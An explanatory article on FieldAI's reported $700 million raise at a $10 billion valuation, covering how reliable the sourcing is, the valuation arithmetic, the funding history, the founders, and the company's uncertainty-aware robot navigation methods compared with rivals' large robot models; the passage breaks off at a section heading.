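# FieldAI's reported $700 million raise at a $10 billion valuation

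## The reported deal and the company behind it

FieldAI, a company in Irvine, California, writes software for steering robots but doesn't build robots. Construction firms, data-centre operators, energy companies and defence bodies run the software on other companies' machines, such as four-legged robots, drones and wheeled vehicles. On 2 October 2026, Business Insider reported that FieldAI was raising $700 million at a valuation of $10 billion, about five times its valuation in August 2025. The new valuation would be close to those of Physical Intelligence and Skild AI, two rivals that also develop general software for robots.

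Robots have worked in factories for decades, mostly by repeating fixed movements in places that engineers arranged around them. A building site changes every day, so a robot crossing it meets ground, people and obstacles that nobody described to it in advance. *“机器人通用大脑”受追捧* (2026), a Chinese account of the deal from 凤凰网, treats the price as a bet that FieldAI's software can cope dependably with such places, which is far harder than training a machine for one job under controlled conditions. FieldAI also faces competition from other companies training general models on data from many kinds of robot, and from several robot makers writing their own software, so it could lose its place in the market even if its product works.

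### One unnamed source

Business Insider got its information from one unnamed person familiar with the deal. *Robot software startup FieldAI is set to raise $700M* (Stanciuc, 2026, The Next Web) reports that FieldAI has signed a term sheet but the round has not closed, and that the company did not respond to a request for comment. The account on 凤凰网 adds that the $10 billion includes the new money and that it is unclear which venture capital firm is leading the round. The story's main business figure, more than $135 million in revenue and customer contracts combined, also comes from an unnamed person.

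Other outlets soon carried the story. *FieldAI Was Reported to Be Raising $700 Million* (HedgeCo.Net, 2026) lists SiliconANGLE and Benzinga among them and notes that FieldAI had made no formal announcement. These articles are based on Business Insider's report, so their number doesn't show how many people have confirmed the deal.

FieldAI's previous round gives some reason to take the leak seriously. In 2025 The Information reported, also from one unnamed person, that the company was in talks to raise several hundred million dollars at a $2 billion valuation. That August FieldAI announced that it had raised $405 million, and GeekWire cited reports by Axios and CNBC that put the valuation at $2 billion. FieldAI's announcement did not include a valuation. CNBC got the figure from someone who asked not to be named, according to OODA Loop, which relayed the CNBC story. If the same pattern holds,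 FieldAI may well confirm the amount raised this time but never the valuation.

On 8 October the Chinese news site DoNews went further than Business Insider. Its short brief, *Field AI获7亿美元B轮融资* (2026), reported that FieldAI had announced the completion of a $700 million Series B, the venture capital round that normally follows a Series A. According to a disclaimer beneath the brief, an AI model generated the text automatically. The brief gives no valuation and names no investors. Much of it matches FieldAI's press release of August 2025, including the testing and use at hundreds of complex industrial sites and the plans to spend the money on product development, global expansion and hiring. A model could easily have produced the brief by merging the October news with the old release. By early December 2026, no announcement from FieldAI and no major outlet's report of a closing had turned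 up to support it. The signed term sheet is therefore still the latest reliably reported stage of the deal.

### What the term sheet settles, and what $10 billion means

A term sheet is a signed outline of an investment's main terms, including the amount, the price per share and the investors' rights. After signing, the investors' lawyers and accountants usually examine the company's books, customer contracts and ownership of its inventions while the two sides negotiate the full agreements. At the closing, both sides sign those agreements, the investors send the money and the company issues the new shares. Until then, most of the term sheet is not normally binding, though promises of confidentiality and of not looking for a better offer in the meantime usually are. The amount and the price can still change, and the deal can still fail. HedgeCo.Net therefore advises professional investors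 to wait for the final terms and the lead investor's name before treating the valuation as settled.

The valuation itself needs some unpacking, because people quote it in two ways. A pre-money valuation is the value that the two sides put on the company before the new money arrives. A post-money valuation includes that money:

post-money valuation = pre-money valuation + new money = price of a new share × number of all shares

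If the $10 billion valuation is post-money, as the account on 凤凰网 says, the new investors get 7% of the company for their $700 million, and the deal values FieldAI at $9.3 billion before the investment. If it is pre-money, the deal values the company at $10.7 billion after the investment, and the new investors get about 6.5%.

Whether the $10 billion valuation includes the new $700 million affects the claim that FieldAI's value has grown fivefold. Forge's *Field AI IPO*, a page on a marketplace for shares in private companies, gives a price of $39.56 per share for the August 2025 round, at a post-money valuation of $2 billion, which implies roughly 50.6 million shares. If FieldAI has issued none since and the $10 billion is post-money, the pre-money value is $9.3 billion, or about $184 a share, and $700 million buys about 3.8 million new shares. Shares bought in August 2025 would then be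 worth 4.65 times what they cost, and the rest of the rise to $10 billion would be the new investors' cash. If the $10 billion is pre-money, the share price rises fivefold, to about $198. Companies like FieldAI also give shares and options to staff, and any issued since the August 2025 round would lower both prices a little.

The $10 billion figure comes from applying the price of the newest share to every share. Nobody has offered that much for the whole company, and the newest shares tend to carry the best rights. According to Forge, the shares FieldAI sold in earlier rounds have a liquidation preference of 1.0, which means that if someone buys the company or it shuts down, their holders can claim back what they paid before founders and staff with ordinary shares receive anything. An investor who pays $184 for a share with that protection is paying partly for the protection, so $184 is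 more than an ordinary share is worth. How much more depends on terms that nobody has published.

### How the price rose

FieldAI's first sizeable round was in December 2023, when it sold $22.7 million of shares at $3.24 each and a further $2.3 million at a lower price, according to Forge. The main buyers were Gates Frontier, a Bill Gates investment firm, and Samsung's venture arm. The company was then worth about $94 million. By the summer of 2024, according to The Information, investors including the chipmaker Nvidia valued it at $500 million.

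In August 2025, FieldAI (2025) announced that it had raised $405 million in "two consecutive rounds", which sources label differently. GeekWire calls them a Series A and a Series A1. Cen (2026), in *FieldAI*, a profile for the research arm of the investment firm Contrary, treats the whole sum as a single Series A. Forge lists a Series A-2 of $86 million and a Series A-3 of $319 million. SiliconANGLE's *Robotics software startup FieldAI raises $405M in funding* (2025) puts the larger round at $315 million and says it closed that month.

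Forge's table lists both rounds with the same date and the same $2 billion valuation, but with share prices of $12.64 for the $86 million round and $39.56 for the larger one. Investors who value a company equally on the same day do not normally pay such different prices. Subtracting the larger round's 8.1 million shares from the total of 50.6 million leaves 42.5 million, worth about $540 million at $12.64 each. That is close to the valuation The Information reported for 2024. Most probably, then, the $86 million came in on 2024 terms, either through a share sale at the time or through an advance that later turned into shares, and FieldAI announced the two sums together a year later. If so, only about $319 million of the $405 million was invested at a $2 billion valuation.

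| Round | Raised | Price per share | Valuation after the round |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | $22.7 million | $3.24 | $94 million |
| 2024 (probable date) | $86 million | $12.64 | about $500 million |
| August 2025 | $319 million | $39.56 | about $2 billion |
| October 2026 (term sheet only) | $700 million | about $184 (calculated) | $10 billion |

In August 2025, investors paid $319 million for about 16% of FieldAI. In the reported 2026 deal, investors would pay $700 million for about 7%. The new round would exceed all the company's previous funding, which Forge puts at $430 million.

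Bezos Expeditions, which manages Amazon founder Jeff Bezos's money, led the larger 2025 round with Prysm Capital and Temasek, Singapore's state investment company, according to SiliconANGLE. FieldAI also named Khosla Ventures, Canaan Partners and Emerson Collective, Laurene Powell Jobs's firm, as investors. FieldAI described the latest round as oversubscribed, meaning that investors offered more money than it took.

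Several backers have business reasons to invest beyond a financial return. Nvidia and Intel, which invested through their venture arms, make the kinds of chips used in robots. BHP, which also invested through its venture arm, runs mines, one of the settings FieldAI designs its software for. Cen writes that the carmaker Hyundai Motor Group invested an undisclosed amount in February 2026. Hyundai controls Boston Dynamics, which makes Spot, a four-legged robot that runs FieldAI's software. Such investors may value early access to a technology as much as the shares, so their participation is weaker evidence about the right price than a purely financial investor's would be.

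### Founders from NASA and DeepMind

Ali Agha, the chief executive, started FieldAI in January 2023. Cen lists three co-founders: David Fan, the chief technology officer; Shayegan Omidshafiei, the president and chief scientist; and Justin Saeheng, who ran operations until he left in 2024. Cen also says Omidshafiei joined a year after the company started. By May 2026 the company had more than 180 employees.

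Agha had worked on self-flying drones at Qualcomm, a chip company, and then spent seven years at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, the NASA centre in California that builds planetary rovers. Intel Capital, one of FieldAI's backers, credits him in *Our Investment in FieldAI* with leading robotics work there. His projects required robots to move through places without a map, satellite positioning or advance information about the ground. In one project, they explored lava tubes, caves left by volcanic flows, as a rehearsal for similar caves on Mars.

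Agha also led a team from the laboratory, Caltech and MIT in the Subterranean Challenge, a multi-year contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Robots had to map and search tunnels, caves and underground city structures. Fan was the team's chief technologist. In 2020 the team won the urban round with 11 walking, wheeled and flying robots. Agha and Fan then used the same software in another DARPA programme, for car-sized vehicles driving fast over open country without trails. Cen regards that software, which estimated the uncertainty in its model of the surroundings, as the intellectual foundation of FieldAI's products. Cen writes that industrial companies had begun to approach the team after seeing its robots at work in places such as coal mines.

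According to FieldAI's team page, Omidshafiei worked closely with Agha at MIT before spending more than five years as a research scientist at Google and DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. He studied reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error as it collects rewards for good outcomes, including cases where several programs learn side by side. The founders therefore included people who had put robots into caves and people who had trained large AI models, and the company is trying to combine both kinds of work in its product.

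### Software for other companies' robots

FieldAI's customers typically have robots already or buy them from the manufacturer. Cen explains that FieldAI attaches a unit with sensors and a computer to each robot, and that its software runs on that computer in place of the manufacturer's navigation software, without needing an internet connection. Customers pay a subscription. DPR Construction, an American builder that began working with FieldAI in 2024, first used the system to have robots photograph a building as it went up, so that staff had a record of progress.

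FieldAI's product is built around what the company calls Field Foundation Models. A foundation model is a large neural network that developers train once on broad data and then use for many tasks. A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from numbers adjusted during training on examples. The best-known foundation models are the language models behind chatbots. If engineers must write and tune new software for each job, site and machine, every new customer costs a robot company nearly as much as the first. A single model that worked across jobs, sites and machines would spread the cost of development over all the company's customers.

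Skills are hard to carry over between robots with different physical forms, which people in the field call embodiments. Examples include four-legged machines, drones and humanoids. To move forward one metre, a rover turns its wheels, but a four-legged robot has to coordinate a dozen motors to avoid falling over. A kerb that the legged robot steps onto easily may stop the rover. In its August 2025 release, FieldAI claimed that its models had already proved themselves on four-legged robots, humanoids, wheeled robots and passenger-sized vehicles, all with the same core software. The release contains no test results, so on its own it supports only the weaker claim that the company has tried its software on all of these.

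Investors and journalists group companies of this kind under "physical AI", which 凤凰网 explains as AI that can act in the real world. A chatbot user who gets a wrong answer can ask again, but a heavy machine that misjudges a trench next to a building crew may injure someone before anybody can correct it. Agha has made this difference the company's main argument against its competitors. In the August 2025 release, he criticised adapting language and image models to robots and dealing with their errors "as an afterthought", and said that FieldAI had designed its models from the start to take risk into account.

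## FieldAI's case: robots that weigh risk before they move

FieldAI's supporters first point to how dangerous its customers' work is. Construction accounted for nearly one in five worker deaths in the United States in 2024, Cen writes, and the death rate in oil and gas extraction is more than twice the average for private industry. The most dangerous task is often an inspection that requires someone to enter a confined space or walk past live energy equipment. A robot could do the inspection instead, but its software will regularly be wrong about what lies ahead, because mines have no satellite signal, building sites keep changing, and dust and darkness spoil sensor readings. FieldAI argues that a robot can still work safely in such places if its software keeps track of how wrong it might be.

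Suppose a robot comes to a dark patch on the floor that is most likely a shadow. Software that stores only the most likely explanation will send the robot straight across. If the software also stores a 5% probability that the patch is a hole, it can slow the robot down, send it around the patch, or collect more readings first. FieldAI's product page, *Field Foundation Models*, lists those three responses.

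Agha calls this "intrinsically risk-aware architectures from the ground up", as Oitzman reports in *FieldAI raises $405M to scale ‘physics first’ foundation models for robots* (2025). In the same article, Vinod Khosla, a FieldAI investor, calls the approach "a pragmatic path forward" and ties its value to how fast the company can deploy it.

Agha's reason for starting "from the ground up" predates the company. *NeBula* (Agha, Otsu and colleagues, 2021) describes the software that ran Team CoSTAR's robots in the Subterranean Challenge. It attributes much of the brittleness of robot software to engineers designing its parts separately. The engineers who write the route planner assume that the map is right, while those who write the mapping software assume that the robot's position is right. Both assumptions can fail at once in a dusty tunnel. If the mapping software passes on only its best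 guess, the planner can't distinguish floor that the sensors measured from floor that the software filled in, and a safety check added at the end can't recover that information.

This is a good argument for passing uncertainty estimates from the sensors to the planner, but a weaker one against starting from a large pretrained model. Engineers can train several copies of such a model, measure how much their outputs differ, and pass that figure to the planner too.

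### From sensor readings to a belief

NeBula is short for Networked Belief-aware Perceptual Autonomy. In robotics, a belief is a probability distribution over the possible states of the robot and its surroundings. NeBula's belief covers the robot's position, the map, the health of the robot's parts, and its radio links. Robots within radio contact share parts of this belief. *An Addendum to NeBula* (2025) describes a second version that, like the first, is meant to allow for differences between a computer's model of the world and the world itself.

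Updating a belief takes two models. The motion model, P(s′ | s, a), gives the probability that action a leads from state s to state s′. The observation model, P(z | s′, a), gives the probability of the sensor reading z if s′ is the true state. Bayes' rule then turns the old belief b into the new belief b′:

b′(s′) = η × P(z | s′, a) × Σₛ P(s′ | s, a) × b(s)

The sum gives the predicted probability of each state after the robot moves. The observation model then gives more weight to states that would explain the reading well, and η rescales the results so they add up to 1.

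The robot might start with a 10% probability that the dark patch is a hole and a 90% probability that it is a wet but solid floor. It scans the patch with lidar, which measures distance by timing laser reflections. A hole might give no reflection 90% of the time, and a wet floor might give none 30% of the time. If the first scan comes back empty, the hole's weight is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 and the wet floor's is 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, so the probability of a hole rises to 0.09 / 0.36, or 25%. A second empty scan raises it to 50% and a third to 75%.

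That arithmetic is valid only if each scan adds fresh evidence. Several scans from one spot may all come back empty for the same reason, for example because the laser's pattern misses the same patch of ground. Team CoSTAR had this problem with STEP, the part of NeBula that judges the ground. When a robot turned from a narrow passage into a new room, the software marked holes that weren't there, because the laser had not yet covered the floor. *STEP* (Dixit, Fan and colleagues, 2023) describes a fix in which the software treats a gap as a hole only after the robot has had a clear view of it from sufficiently different positions. Mud and water reflect the laser weakly, so the software also marks a gap surrounded by weak reflections as deep water.

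Dixit and colleagues estimate the height of the ground with a Kalman filter, which averages the current estimate with each new reading and gives more weight to the more certain of the two. If the map puts a patch of ground at 10 cm with a typical error of 2 cm, and an equally reliable reading gives 14 cm, the new estimate is 12 cm with a typical error of 1.4 cm. Readings quickly become less reliable with distance. A robot would have to know its orientation to within 0.06 degrees to detect a 10 cm step from 100 m away, so STEP applies different thresholds to near and distant ground.

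NeBula also uses the belief to decide where to look. Its planner weighs the information a movement should provide against the effort and danger of making it, so a robot may take a few steps sideways to see behind a pillar before choosing a route. When the estimate of the robot's position becomes unreliable, NeBula can steer using only the speed estimate, and if that fails too, it can stop the robot.

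### From a belief to the cost of crossing

*STEP* (Fan, Otsu and colleagues, 2021), the first paper on the method, gives its full name as Stochastic Traversability Evaluation and Planning. Traversability means how safely and easily a particular robot can cross a piece of ground. STEP divides the ground into a grid and expresses the traversability of each cell as a cost. The cost is higher if the cell is close to an obstacle, if there is a big step up or down to the next cell, or if the robot might tip over, slip or lose its footing there. Each type of robot needs its own rules for converting terrain into cost.

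Because the map is uncertain, each cell has a distribution of possible costs. A cell in plain view and one hidden behind rubble can have the same average cost, but the hidden cell's distribution is much wider because the sensors have barely covered it. The width also depends on the hazard. For collisions, it comes mainly from errors in the robot's estimate of its position. For holes, it grows with distance because the laser's measurements become sparser.

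STEP has to reduce each cell's distribution to a single number so that a planner can compare routes. How it does this largely determines how the system behaves.

### Judging a route by its worst outcomes

Suppose a robot can take either of two routes. Route A always costs 12. Route B costs 8 with probability 0.95 and 60 with probability 0.05. On average B is cheaper:

0.95 × 8 + 0.05 × 60 = 10.6

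A planner that minimises the average therefore takes B and gets into serious trouble on one trip in 20. Using the 90th percentile instead doesn't help, because the bad outcome lies in the last 5% and B's cost at the 90th percentile is still 8.

STEP uses conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure from finance that averages the cost over the worst share of outcomes. In the worst 10% of outcomes for route B, half are crossings that cost 60 and half are ordinary crossings that cost 8, so the CVaR is 34. Route A's CVaR is 12, so a cautious planner takes route A.

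Fan and colleagues give the general formula, in which R is the uncertain cost and α sets how much of the distribution to ignore. An α of 0.9 ignores the best 90% and averages the worst 10%:

CVaR_α(R) = minimum over c of [ c + E[max(R − c, 0)] / (1 − α) ]

Here c is a threshold, and E is the expected value of the part of the cost above c. For route B, the minimum is at c = 8, which gives 8 + (0.05 × 52) / 0.1 = 34, as before.

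Raising α makes the robot more cautious. At α = 0 the CVaR is simply the average, so the robot chooses B. The two routes are tied at α = 0.35, and at any higher setting it chooses A. Fan and colleagues ran 50 simulations with random maps and found that the robot usually took short routes at low settings and long detours at high ones. On a wheeled robot's map of an abandoned subway, raising α closed narrow openings and made obstacles larger. Using probabilities also made the robot's route more stable, whereas an earlier version without them kept changing its route as sensor noise made obstacles appear and vanish.

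A robot must do this calculation for thousands of cells, several times a second. Fan and colleagues save time by assuming that every hazard's cost follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and that the hazards are independent of one another. The CVaR then depends only on the mean μ and the standard deviation σ:

CVaR_α = μ + σ × φ(Φ⁻¹(α)) / (1 − α)

φ is the height of the standard bell curve at a given point, and Φ is the area beneath the curve up to that point. At α = 0.9, the fraction equals about 1.75. A cell in plain view with a mean cost of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.05 has a CVaR of 0.29. A hidden cell with the same mean and a standard deviation of 0.3 has a CVaR of 0.73. The subway map marked anything above 0.5 as risky, so on that scale the robot would avoid the hidden cell until it had a better view.

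The shortcut works badly for the events CVaR is supposed to catch. Route B's costs look nothing like a bell curve. For the worst 10% of outcomes, a bell curve with the same mean and standard deviation gives a CVaR of 30.5, not far below the true 34. But for the worst 5%, it gives 34 when the true figure is 60. STEP applies the shortcut to cells, and a cell that is either solid floor or an open shaft has the same lopsided distribution as route B. Hazards also aren't always independent, since a robot on a wet slope is more likely both to slip and to tip over.

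To find a route, STEP adds up the CVaRs of the cells along each candidate path, adds a small penalty for distance, and searches for the lowest total. In NeBula this search reaches 40 m ahead. A second planner works out the next 8 m in detail, accounting for the robot's speed, tilt and clearance, and revises the plan 20 to 50 times a second. It also slows the robot where the risk is high, so that an accident does less damage, and brakes if every movement it can find would end in a collision.

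The planner may exceed the risk limit at a penalty, because a robot with a fixed limit would sometimes find no acceptable way forward and stay put. If the robot is trapped, the software lowers α step by step until it finds a way out. That makes sense for an unaccompanied robot in a cave, where a stranded robot would be lost. But next to a building crew, the robot should usually stand still and call for help, so anyone buying FieldAI's product would want to know which rule it follows.

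According to Cen, Agha argues that industrial robots need a reliability closer to 99.999%, because a site often leaves no margin for error. How hard that is to achieve depends on whether failures are counted per hour or per planning decision. One failure per 100,000 hours would mean about 11 years of continuous work between failures. One failure per 100,000 decisions would mean a failure about every 83 minutes if the robot makes 20 decisions a second.

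### Research since the company was founded

FieldAI's researchers still use probabilities, but have replaced many of the hand-written rules about terrain with neural networks. *UNRealNet* (Triest, Fan and colleagues, 2024) addresses the poor view a small robot gets from cheap sensors. Triest did the work as an intern at FieldAI. The team scanned floors at three active construction sites with laser scanners accurate to about a millimetre, fine enough to show loose wires. From these scans they calculated what a robot's lidar would have recorded from thousands of positions, added noise, and trained a network to recover the true shape of the ground from the degraded data. For every 5 cm cell, the network predicts features such as step height, slope and roughness, each with a mean and a standard deviation.

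Traversability is then the probability that every feature stays below the robot's limit:

p = product over all features of Φ((limit − μ) / σ)

Suppose the network predicts a step of 12 cm with a standard deviation of 4 cm, and a slope of 20 degrees with a standard deviation of 5 degrees. For a legged robot that can manage 20 cm steps and 30-degree slopes, the probability of a safe crossing is about 95%. For a small rover with the same slope limit but a step limit of 8 cm, it is about 16%. Because only the limits change and not the network, the method provides a documented basis for FieldAI's claim of one core for many robots, at least for judging the shape of the ground. However, Triest and colleagues demonstrated it only on legged robots.

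The network beat standard methods of mapping and of filling gaps in maps by up to 40%. Those methods don't produce probabilities, so the comparison used the network's mean predictions and didn't test whether its standard deviations were the right size.

FieldAI has applied for an American patent on almost the same procedure, including the precise and synthetic scans and the probability that each feature stays below a critical value. Prosecution Insights' *System and Method for Uncertainty-Aware Traversability Estimation with Optimum-Fidelity Scan Data* (2026), a page that tracks the application, shows that the company filed it in February 2025, a year after a provisional version. In January 2026 the patent office withdrew a final rejection in response to FieldAI's arguments. The examiner then rejected the main claims on new grounds, as an obvious combination of three earlier patent filings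 on automated driving. Applicants often overcome such rejections, and a method can work even if it is obvious. But the office had not granted the patent by late May 2026, so FieldAI had no right at that point to stop others from using the method, which the UNRealNet paper explains in detail.

STEP's engineers wrote the cost rules by hand, and UNRealNet still relies on limits that a person sets. *TravSUITE* (Triest, Shaban and colleagues, 2026), a joint paper from Carnegie Mellon University and FieldAI, describes a network that learns the costs from recordings of expert driving. Its training uses inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for costs that would give the expert's path the lowest total cost. If experts always drive round a certain kind of bush, the network learns to give those bushes a high cost without anyone writing a rule. The network also learns to fill in hidden parts of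 the map, because the recordings include what the vehicle's sensors picked up later from closer by. It gives a range of costs for each map cell, and the planner can reduce that range to one number with CVaR, as in STEP.

The team tested this with a full-sized all-terrain vehicle on a snowy course about 1.4 km long. Filling in the map and allowing for risk together cut navigation errors by 80% and made the vehicle 5% faster, so extra caution need not slow a vehicle down. The 80% is the combined effect of both changes, though, and comes from one vehicle. Triest and colleagues call their risk adjustment simple.

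*Enter the Mind Palace* (Ginting, Kim and colleagues, 2025), from FieldAI and Stanford University, describes software meant to help a robot answer questions that depend on earlier visits, such as whether an office is missing anything that people there usually eat for breakfast. The software turns each outing into a map of areas, viewpoints and objects, then decides whether to look through old images or send the robot to check. It was tested on 150 questions about three simulated places and two real ones, an office and an industrial site that robots had recorded over six months. It got 65% right using about 23 images, while a simpler method that gave a large model 100 images at once got 53%. A second version, which stops searching old images when another is unlikely to change the plan, got 62% right using about 16.

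Every method in that comparison used GPT-4o, a general language and image model from OpenAI. FieldAI's chief executive criticises adapting such models to robots, but here GPT-4o only chooses where to search and composes the answer, while a separate planner moves the robot. That separation seems wise, since about a third of the answers were wrong. FieldAI's product page describes a similar approach in general terms, saying it "places data-driven models into an overall structure where they can be useful".

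### The parts of the product

FieldAI uses the name Field Foundation Models both for the whole product and for one of its three layers. Cen's slightly different breakdown has a dynamics model, a model for several robots and a safety layer, all working through what the company calls a Belief World Model. The table lists each part with the nearest published method.

| Part | What it does, by FieldAI's or Cen's account | Nearest published method |
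|---|---|---|
| Dynamics Foundation Models | Balance, movement and handling of objects; the only layer specific to one type of robot | STEP's separate motion model for each robot, which engineers wrote by hand |
| Field Foundation Models (middle layer) | Risk, memory and reasoning during long missions | UNRealNet and TravSUITE for terrain; the Mind Palace software for memory |
| Multiagent Foundation Models | Dividing a job among different robots | NeBula's mission planner, which assigned tasks to a mixed team |
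| Belief World Model | A constantly updated estimate of the surroundings and its uncertainty | NeBula's shared belief |
| Safety and risk layer | Checking commands before the robot carries them out | STEP's risk limits; the method in the patent application |

The right-hand column shows that FieldAI's staff know how to build such parts. But all of those methods come from research projects, and outsiders can rely only on the company's statements about how much of them went into the product. FieldAI's product page gives no model sizes, training data or error rates.

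In an example from an article on Future Nexus, the world model assesses the terrain before a robot steps onto unstable ground, and the dynamics model assesses whether the robot's joints can bear the load. Sacra, a firm that profiles private companies, says the dynamics model can also detect slipping or stumbling. This split would explain how FieldAI can add a new type of robot without rebuilding everything, since only the dynamics model has to change.

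Cen's description of the safety layer is harder to reconcile with Agha's argument. The layer evaluates and filters commands that the dynamics and multi-robot models have already generated, which sounds like the late checks Agha criticises in other companies' products. Any difference would have to come from the Belief World Model. If every part draws on the same probabilities, the filter has all the information the planner had, and the order of the steps matters much less. That would match NeBula's design, but FieldAI has not published enough about the product to confirm it.

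FieldAI also claims its system "stops hallucinations before they become actions". Software can do that only for errors it has marked as uncertain. If a network assigns a 1% risk to ground that gives way one time in five, the planner will cross it even with every safeguard on. Avoiding this requires what engineers call calibration, which means that about 5% of the patches given a 5% chance of trouble do cause trouble. Calibration is hardest in unfamiliar places, FieldAI's market, because the network has few similar examples to go on. Agha and colleagues acknowledged the problem in 2021, when they listed undetected edge cases and "unknown unknowns" among the reasons NeBula's robots still occasionally failed.

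FieldAI supplies the software on a sensor and computer unit that it attaches to a robot or, according to Sacra, as firmware installed on the robot itself. A program called EDGE runs the models on the robot. Cen puts EDGE's response time at under a tenth of a second. Boston Dynamics's Spot, which has a top speed of 1.6 metres a second, would travel less than 16 cm in that time. A robot that had to wait for a distant server would travel further before reacting, and deep in a mine it might get no response at all.

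Published work makes it plausible that the terrain software can run on the robot itself. STEP's analysis of the ground used about one core of an ordinary processor, and TravSUITE ran on a laptop with a powerful graphics chip. The memory research, however, relied on GPT-4o, which runs on remote servers. If FieldAI's product really works without a connection, it must either use a smaller model for memory questions or leave this ability out.

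### Learning across the fleet

The last part of FieldAI's case is that its robots keep improving after a sale by sharing what they learn. Cen reports that Agha said at an event in 2026 that if a robot in Japan learns from stepping on wet concrete, a robot in San Diego will have the skill the next day, and that this makes progress "exponentially fast". Every new customer would then improve the product for all the others, and rivals with fewer robots in use would fall further behind. A second FieldAI page titled *Field Foundation Models* includes a gallery of projects that calls the company's collection of robot data "unparalleled".

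Cen calls the method federated learning. Usually, this means each site trains its own copy of a model and shares only the changes to the model's internal numbers, so a builder's photographs never leave its site. A central server averages the changes and sends the improved model to every site. But Cen also writes that the robots upload their data to FieldAI's cloud platform for analysis. FieldAI may analyse each customer's data for that customer and share only the model changes more widely, but Cen doesn't make this clear, and a mine or a defence body would want to know before signing.

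The best reason to expect a benefit from a fleet is that it encounters rare events more often. If one kind of slip happens once in 1,000 hours of work, a single robot will experience it perhaps twice a year, while a fleet of 200 will experience it every five hours on average. Knowledge about the ground should also transfer fairly easily between types of robot, because networks like UNRealNet describe the terrain separately from the robot's limits. A skill such as recovering from a slip transfers much less well because it depends on the robot's body.

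Even so, "exponentially fast" is hard to believe. Once the software handles the common problems, the remaining ones are rarer and take longer to collect. To see ten examples of a fault that occurs once in 100,000 hours, engineers would need about a million hours of operation, which would take 200 robots two and a half years at 2,000 hours a year each. Safety testing would also slow progress, because an update that helps in Japan could cause a new fault in San Diego. A company aiming for 99.999% would have to test each update before sending it to heavy machines overnight.

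Other companies are working on the same idea. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), by a team that includes engineers from the robot maker AgiBot and from Infinigence AI, describes collective learning across 96 robots. FieldAI's papers on terrain and memory don't test fleet learning. The most useful evidence would be a yearly record of how often people had to step in at newly added sites as the fleet grew.

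Two of FieldAI's selling points, its low need for data and the data it has already collected, are also in some tension. The company says its architecture needs "orders of magnitude less data and compute" than mainstream approaches. If so, a rival that adopted a similar architecture could catch up without a large fleet, and years of collected data would offer little protection. If reliability depends on thousands of rare cases, the data would be a real advantage, but then the low data requirement would apply only to getting a robot started at a site, and FieldAI would need a very large fleet to reach the standard Agha has set.

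## The case for large models trained on many robots' data

Physical Intelligence, Skild AI and Google DeepMind expect a general model trained on enough varied data to overtake systems designed for one kind of setting. Carolina Parada, DeepMind's head of robotics, wants to build "the intelligence layer that can be used by every robot", according to The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room*. If this worked well, a mine could buy the same model as a warehouse, and FieldAI's experience with dust and rubble would be worth much less.

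### The bitter lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019), one of the founders of reinforcement learning, reviewed 70 years of AI research and concluded that general methods that draw on computing power work best in the end, "and by a large margin". He argues that researchers keep missing this because computing power hardly changes during a single project, so those who want quick results build in what they know about the problem. But computing power gets exponentially cheaper, and within a few years the methods that can use far more of it do better. Sutton names two such methods, search and learning. Chess programs that searched vast numbers of positions beat those built around expert strategy, and networks that learned from examples outperformed hand-designed rules for recognising objects.

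By this argument, the most vulnerable parts of FieldAI's approach are those where engineers specified what makes ground dangerous, such as STEP's hazard rules and UNRealNet's limits on step height and slope. A network trained on enough recordings of robots crossing ground might learn warning signs that nobody thought to list, such as the shine of wet clay. FieldAI's researchers have already moved in this direction with TravSUITE, which learns its costs from recorded driving. Other parts look safer, because Bayes' rule holds in any environment and a planner that compares many possible routes is using search, one of Sutton's two methods.

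Sutton doesn't say when the general method will win, so FieldAI could have years of good sales first. He also assumes a supply of experience. A chess program can play itself millions of times, but a robot learns about mud by walking through it at normal speed, and is sometimes damaged in the process. How soon the lesson applies to robots therefore depends on whether somebody finds an easier way to gather experience. Physical Intelligence pools recordings from many robots, while Skild relies heavily on simulation.

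### From pictures and words to movement

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes the model that Physical Intelligence released in April 2026, which has about five billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

The company started with Gemma 3, a Google model with four billion parameters, already trained on images and text. The model could therefore recognise a spoon and connect it with soup before training on any robot data. Robot recordings are far too scarce to teach a model all of that from scratch.

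Next came recordings from one-armed and two-armed robots, some fixed in place and some on wheels. Each recording pairs what the robot's cameras and joint sensors registered with the commands its motors received. Training makes the recorded commands as probable as possible:

maximise the average of log π(aₜ … aₜ₊H | oₜ₋T … oₜ, C)

Here π is the model, the a's are the next commands, the o's are recent observations, and C is the instruction with any other context. The team also used videos of people doing chores and recordings of robots failing. To stop the model copying the failures, they labelled recordings with their speed, a quality score from 1 to 5, and any mistakes. When the robot is working, the software prompts the model for quality 5 and no mistakes.

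A smaller network of 860 million parameters, which the team calls the action expert, produces the movements. It starts with random numbers and refines them in five passes into a sequence of 50 commands. This method lets it choose between equally good movements instead of averaging them. If half the people who recorded a task reached round the left of a cup and half round the right, a network that averaged their movements would knock the cup over. Most of the company's robots take 50 commands a second, so a sequence covers one second. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 commands before switching to a new sequence based on newer images.

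Unlike FieldAI's published planners, π0.7 has no map of hazards and no separate estimate of danger. The probabilities it learns describe which movement a demonstrator would have made, not how bad the result would be if that movement were wrong.

### Skild's simulated robots

Skild trains its model, Skild Brain, on trillions of simulated episodes and millions of real-world frames, Cen writes, and then fine-tunes it on data from robots at work. A simulator calculates how a virtual robot's joints and feet interact with its surroundings. Engineers can run thousands of virtual robots at once and vary their weight, leg length or grip. Virtual robots can also fall repeatedly without damaging anything, so simulation is the closest robotics comes to a chess program learning by playing itself. This may threaten FieldAI more than recordings of kitchen work do, because its customers worry about falls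 and slips.

A simulator contains only the physics its programmers put in, so a robot that learned to walk on simulated gravel may slip on real gravel with wet sand underneath. Correcting such errors requires real data, and Skild may not have much of it. At 25 frames a second, ten million frames is only about 110 hours of video.

According to Cen, Skild aims mainly at structured indoor places such as warehouses, and in April 2026 it bought a warehouse robotics business from Zebra Technologies. So although this rival's training method could suit rough ground, the company is concentrating on flat floors for now.

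### Two labels for overlapping methods

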